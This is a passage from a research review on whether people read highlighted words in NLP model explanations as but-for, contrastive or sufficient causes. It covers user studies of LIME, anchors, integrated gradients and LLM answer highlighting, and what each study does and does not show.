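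For text that a model generates, how important a word seems could also depend on which tokens the reader sees. In the maps that Nguyen examined, 36% of the credit went to formatting tokens that mark the parts of a conversation, and another 10% to the developer's standing instructions. A tool that hides these tokens and rescales the remaining colours to fill the range would make every word of the user's question redder. People who judge colours by comparing them with the rest of the text would not know what was missing. This is a guess based on experiments with single sentences, and a prompt can run to thousands of words.

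### What an importance rating leaves open

The ratings support only a limited criticism of heat maps, because most people can see which words a map presents as important, and the distortions are small compared with the effect of colour. The distortions matter most when two words have similar scores, or when a reader is deciding whether a faintly coloured word counted at all. Several participants treated very pale words as if they had no colour. It is also unclear how far the results apply to highlights with only two levels. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) studied marks on images, and in one example the same map got six positive responses as a heat map but only three when reduced to marked and unmarked areas.

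A larger gap is that the question doesn't establish what kind of cause participants take the word to be. Suppose "Don" is bright red in "Great Service, Thanks Don." and three participants rate its importance 6. One thinks the label would change if "Don" were missing. Another thinks the name made "positive" more likely than "negative", but that "Great" would have been enough without it. The third thinks the model would call any review that mentions Don positive. These are roughly the but-for, contrastive and sufficient readings. Even a bar chart that removed every distortion would not show which one a participant had in mind. To distinguish the readings, researchers would have to ask people what the model will do when the text changes, and compare their answers with the output of a real model.

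## Experiments on what people predict about the model from a highlight

In a simulation test, people predict a model's output for a particular text, and researchers compare those predictions with the real output. Researchers usually use this test to find out whether an explanation helps people understand the model. It can also show what kind of cause people took a highlighted word to be, as long as different interpretations lead to different predictions.

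### How a prediction can reveal a reading

Take the invented review classifier for which either "superb" or "wonderful" is enough for a positive label, and suppose that "filthy" cancels out one word of praise. Without praise, the label is negative. A tool marks only "superb" in "Superb food and wonderful staff". Another tool marks only "shares" in the headline "Minister says club sponsor sold shares", which the other invented classifier labels Business. Three questions would test the three readings:

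| Question | Reading it tests | Prediction from a reader who has it | Real output |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if "superb" disappears? | But-for cause | Negative | Positive |
| What is the output for "Superb food, filthy rooms"? | Sufficient reason | Positive | Negative |
| Without "shares", is the headline Sport or World? | Contrast | Sport if the reader's foil was Sport, World if it was World | Sport |

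The direction of the errors matters more than their number. If an explanation is useless, people who see it should predict about as well as people who don't. If people misread the explanation, they should make more errors where their reading leads to the wrong prediction, and fewer where it happens to lead to the right one.

Researchers have rarely designed tests to separate the readings this way. Yin and Neubig, for example, gave students a contrastive choice but did not test the other two readings.

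### Knowing when an explanation applies

In their 2018 paper on anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could tell which new cases an explanation covers. An anchor states the conditions that are sufficient for a prediction, while LIME gives weights without stating where else they hold. For example, LIME gave "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad". A reader who applied that weight to a sentence containing "not good" would wrongly expect "not" to make the prediction more positive there too.

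The participants were 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. They predicted the outputs of a model that estimated people's incomes, a model that estimated whether released prisoners would be rearrested, and a system that answered questions about two images. They made predictions before and after seeing explanations, and could answer "I don't know". The table gives the percentage of cases in which they made a prediction, followed by the percentage of those predictions that were correct.

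| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 79.6 / 54.8 | 89.2 / 68.3 | 43.1 / 100.0 |
| Rearrest | 63.5 / 83.1 | 55.4 / 98.1 | 24.6 / 97.8 |
| First image | 39.8 / 61.5 | 71.5 / 57.5 | 31.9 / 93.0 |
| Second image | 30.8 / 68.4 | 54.2 / 76.3 | 27.3 / 98.9 |

On the first image, LIME made people much more willing to predict but no more accurate. Multiplying the averages suggests that the share of all questions they got wrong rose from about 15% to 30%. They seem to have applied weights from one question to others where the weights did not hold. Practice alone can't explain the increase in predictions, because people who saw anchors had just as much practice and made fewer predictions than before.

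This is the best evidence in any of these experiments that people treat marked features as sufficient when they are not, but it is indirect. Many participants said that anchors were easier to apply than LIME's weights, which have to be added up, so some errors may have been arithmetic mistakes. The format also favoured anchors, because a rule includes the condition under which it applies. None of the tasks involved classifying a text, although the explanations for the image system were about words in the question.

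The high accuracy with anchors also depends on letting people abstain, since anchors mainly helped people recognise when they did not know the answer. By the same multiplication, people with LIME predicted about 61% of all income cases correctly, compared with 43% for people with an anchor. People with LIME also predicted a larger share correctly on the other three tasks.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

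Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made people answer every question, because letting them abstain favours explanations that apply to very few cases. They tested LIME, anchors and three other methods on film reviews and income records. The 32 participants, undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 answers.

In the *forward* test, participants studied 16 examples of the model's behaviour and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the *counterfactual* test, they saw a review with the model's output and predicted the output for an edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases so that people could not succeed by guessing the correct label, and so that half of the edits changed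 the output.

For film reviews, participants correctly predicted the model's output about 63% of the time without explanations. LIME raised this by 1.0 percentage point and anchors by 1.7. A combination of several methods gave the largest gain, 3.8 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, and the margins of error were 9 to 13 points either way, so the experiment does not rule out a useful benefit or some harm.

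LIME did help with income records, by about 11 points. One possible reason is that every record has the same few fields, so a weight learned from one record can be useful for the next, whereas two film reviews may share hardly any informative words.

The counterfactual test nearly tests the but-for reading, but the edits often changed several words at once. In one case, the model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model classified it as negative. After participants saw explanations, only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

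The anchor for the original review was the single word "bittersweet", which gives no information about a review without that word. LIME didn't help either, since it gave tiny weights to five words, three of which the edit replaced. Hase and Bansal conclude that better explanations need to distinguish sufficient factors from necessary ones. Someone who mistook "bittersweet" for a but-for cause would correctly predict a change to negative, so a correct prediction can come from a wrong reading.

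People can't reliably judge whether an explanation has helped them. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did", and found no evidence that they predicted better after explanations they rated highly. The participants saw lists of words with weights rather than text with coloured words, so highlighting could have a different effect.

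### Choosing which words to change

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked people to make edits themselves rather than predict the effect of an edit. These edits give more direct evidence of the but-for reading because they show which words people expect to make a difference.

They recruited 173 crowdworkers for a task involving two models that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. One was a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word, and the other was based on BERT. The models were right on 88% and 90% of reviews, while people are right only about 60% of the time. Participants guessed the model's output, then had three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident or changed its answer. They could rephrase the review or change incidental details, but not the guest's experience of the hotel. After every edit they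 saw the new output.

Each participant worked on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. Depending on their group, they saw highlights during training, but nobody saw any during the test. The results for the BERT model were:

| Help during training | Correct guesses | Outputs changed in training | Outputs changed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
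| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a linear imitation of BERT | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| Those weights and a list of cue words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

None of the highlights made people significantly better at guessing the model's output. In the test, only the group with the list of cue words changed significantly more outputs than the group without help. The list gave the 20 strongest words for each category across many reviews. A person editing a new review needs to know how words generally affect the output, while a highlight shows only which words mattered in one review.

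Participants acted as if changing a highlighted word would change the output, as the but-for reading implies. With LIME, 67% of the first words they replaced were among the most strongly highlighted fifth of the review, compared with 51% for integrated gradients. Yet editing words highlighted by LIME lowered the model's confidence less than editing words highlighted by integrated gradients. LIME's weights also reflect copies of the review missing several words, so a large weight does not guarantee that replacing one word will have much effect.

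This does not establish that people firmly believed the but-for reading, because they had to start editing somewhere and a highlighted word was an obvious place to try. Arora and colleagues compare the figures with the 20% expected if people chose words at random, not with how often people who saw no highlights changed the same words. The rules also steered people towards incidental phrases, such as "My husband and I", which the models may have relied on anyway.

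### When the model disagrees with the reader

People can predict a good model's output by working out the right answer themselves. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) argues that this makes many simulation tests misleading. *Belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument by whether it seems believable instead of whether it is logically valid. For example, people reject a valid argument that birds cannot fly more often than an argument of the same form about cats.

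To separate understanding from belief, González and colleagues used two models that answer questions by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. One usually gave sensible answers. They trained the other to select the first occurrence of the question's last word in the passage. Asked when a name was "first recorded", it would answer "recorded". They also tested both models on passages with an added sentence that misleads models but not people.

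The 123 participants predicted which words the model would select. Some saw no highlights, while others saw highlights on the ten tokens that scored highest under plain gradients or integrated gradients. Everyone saw the model's actual answer after each prediction, so they could learn from it. In the table, the first number is the percentage of predictions that matched the model, and the second is the percentage that matched the correct answer.

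| Model and passage | No highlights | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible model, ordinary passage | 45 / 46 | 84 / 88 | 79 / 81 |
| Sensible model, misleading sentence added | 38 / 48 | 52 / 35 | 49 / 60 |
| Last-word model, ordinary passage | 16 / 48 | 58 / 22 | 69 / 6 |
| Last-word model, misleading sentence added | 12 / 34 | 63 / 18 | 72 / 15 |

Without highlights, people did not discover the last-word rule and often predicted the correct answer instead of the model's. Highlights helped them stop expecting the model to answer correctly. A researcher who tested only the sensible model on ordinary passages would prefer integrated gradients, but plain gradients worked better for the model that behaved strangely.

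Still, people may have improved by learning to choose from the highlighted words, without understanding what caused the model's answers. They could see the highlights while making their predictions, and the highlighted words could include the answer itself. For the sensible model, highlights raised the share of *correct* answers from 46% to as much as 88%, which suggests that they helped people find the answer in the passage. Hase and Bansal had withheld explanations in their forward test to avoid this problem. González and colleagues reply that withholding them makes the model's behaviour too hard to learn from a few examples, so people fall back on their own beliefs.

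In a second experiment, 48 people saw highlights from two models and chose the model they thought would perform better. When they compared the sensible model with the last-word model, they chose correctly 89% of the time with plain gradients and 95% with integrated gradients. When the alternative was a smaller, less accurate model that made mistakes of a more ordinary kind, they chose correctly 85% of the time with plain gradients but only 52% with integrated gradients. In half of the comments on these integrated gradients highlights, people complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. González and colleagues point out that the highlights may still have been more faithful. Readers who reject them as nonsense may have read them correctly, but they won't learn much from them.

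### Highlighted facts in language models' answers

Newer studies ask people to judge whether a language model's answer is right, instead of predicting what the model will do. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) introduces a prompt that makes a model repeat the question with key facts marked, then mark where its answer refers to those facts. The interface shows the marks as coloured highlights. In the examples that teach the model what to mark, a key fact is a phrase the question can't be answered without. That is a but-for claim about the question, and it may not be true of how the model reached its answer.

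In the user study, 63 students checked answers that 2024 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, gave to arithmetic and reading questions. Half of the answers were wrong. Each student checked ten answers, with up to two minutes for each, and saw them either with highlights or with the highlights removed.

| | Highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
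| Right judgements when the model was right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Right judgements when the model was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights made people faster, but people accepted 45% of wrong answers with them, compared with 28% without. Results varied a great deal from person to person. If the reported spreads are standard deviations across roughly 31 students per group, the gain on right answers could easily be due to chance, but the drop in performance on wrong answers probably isn't.

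Nguyen and colleagues expect highlights to improve overall accuracy in practice because models are usually right. By their figures, this happens only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Even then, accuracy improves because people accept more of the model's right answers, and in medicine or law that may not make up for the additional mistakes they miss.

The students made a systematic error, but the study does not identify the causal reading behind it. They may have thought that an answer must be right if the highlights showed it using facts from the question, although an answer can use all the right numbers and still subtract where it should add. They may also have checked only the highlighted phrases, or taken the colours as a sign of care. The shorter time is consistent with any of these explanations.

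Highlighted evidence does not always have this effect. *PageGuide* (2026) presents a browser extension that points users to evidence on the web page they are reading. When users checked answers, this evidence raised their accuracy from 71% to 86% for correct answers and from 60% to 70% for incorrect ones. Checking correct answers took 71 seconds instead of 82, while the time for incorrect answers hardly changed. Perhaps evidence on a page helps because it gives people something outside the answer to compare it with. To check the arithmetic in a highlighted answer, people have to redo it. But the two studies used different tasks and displays, so comparing them cannot show whether this explanation is right.

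Sun describes a fact-checking experiment in which participants saw a model's verdict on each claim and could click to reveal two passages of evidence. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. Most participants (64%) opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. This high rate of use is not evidence that participants saw the passages as causes of the verdict, because people can use a passage to check a verdict without any belief about whether the model relied on it.

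### Adding a written account

If readers infer the wrong causes from highlighted words, one remedy is to explain the causes in writing. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* reports a study of such a tool with 18 computer science undergraduates. They used three pages that analysed a language model in different ways, including the page with the heat map and its written explanation.

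The students answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Average scores were 95% for novices, 98% for students with intermediate experience and 100% for experts. The paper concludes that the written accounts helped to close the gap between the groups. They may have, but the paper does not report a condition without them, and scores this high leave little room for experience to make a difference. The students also often asked the researcher running the session for help. They found the heat map confusing even with its written account, and it had the lowest rating for ease of use in the study.

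A written account can also contain a causal claim that the heat map does not support. One account included the claim that a strong score between a full stop and the next word suggested that "the model recognized the need to start a new sentence". ELIA's automatic check marked this claim as verified because both tokens' scores were above a threshold, but high scores do not show that the model recognised a need. The software's own text thus contained the kind of social attribution that readers might otherwise make themselves. Even this lenient check rejected about 11% of the claims it examined across the three heat-map methods.

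Fluent prose may do little to help someone predict a model's behaviour. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model stood in for the human reader and predicted another model's answers to altered questions. Explanations that named the most important sentences helped it most, while rewriting the top-ranked evidence as fluent text helped only very slightly. People may respond differently, especially if fluent writing persuades them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran this kind of test with 28 student volunteers, but the explanations were models' written justifications, not highlights.

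### Misreading and other reasons for failure

A poor prediction after a highlight has at least three explanations besides a wrong causal reading. One is that the highlight may be unfaithful, so that even someone who reads it as intended will be wrong. This could explain part of LIME's poor results with the BERT model. It cannot explain the results for the linear model in the same study, because those highlights came from the model's own weights. Participants who saw them guessed the output correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% without highlights.

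The task seems a better explanation there. To predict the linear model's output, participants had to remember weights from earlier reviews and add up the effects of all the words in a new one. They could use the information more easily when editing. With highlights in view, they changed 37% of the linear model's outputs, compared with 8% for people who saw none. Without highlights in the test, the figures were 16% and 15%. In the test, they lowered the model's confidence by about 3 points more than the other group did, which the paper's text describes as significant, although its table gives a range that includes zero.

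Lack of attention is harder to rule out. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned by the time they made predictions. González and colleagues note that crowdworkers have a reason to hurry, and that people under time pressure rely more on what they already believe. The edits in the hotel study suggest that its participants were paying attention, because people who ignored the highlights would not have changed highlighted words so often.

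Given these alternatives, Hase and Bansal's results for text show only that the explanations gave no detectable help. The hotel study shows that people act on highlights as if they marked but-for causes, and that this often fails, but it does not show that they held a mistaken belief. The experiment with the last-word model shows that people can base their predictions on their own answers instead of an understanding of the model. Only the overconfident predictions with LIME in the anchors study look much like a wrong causal reading, and they did not involve highlighted text.

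No published experiment appears to have asked readers directly which causal claim they took from a highlight. A researcher could do this with a simple classifier whose rules are fully known, so that the highlight's faithfulness would not be in doubt. Participants would see one highlighted text, predict the output after a word is deleted, predict the output for a new text, and choose between two alternatives. They would then say in their own words what the highlight meant. If most of them expected the label to change to negative without "superb", and said that the label depended on that word, this would be strong evidence for the but-for reading.
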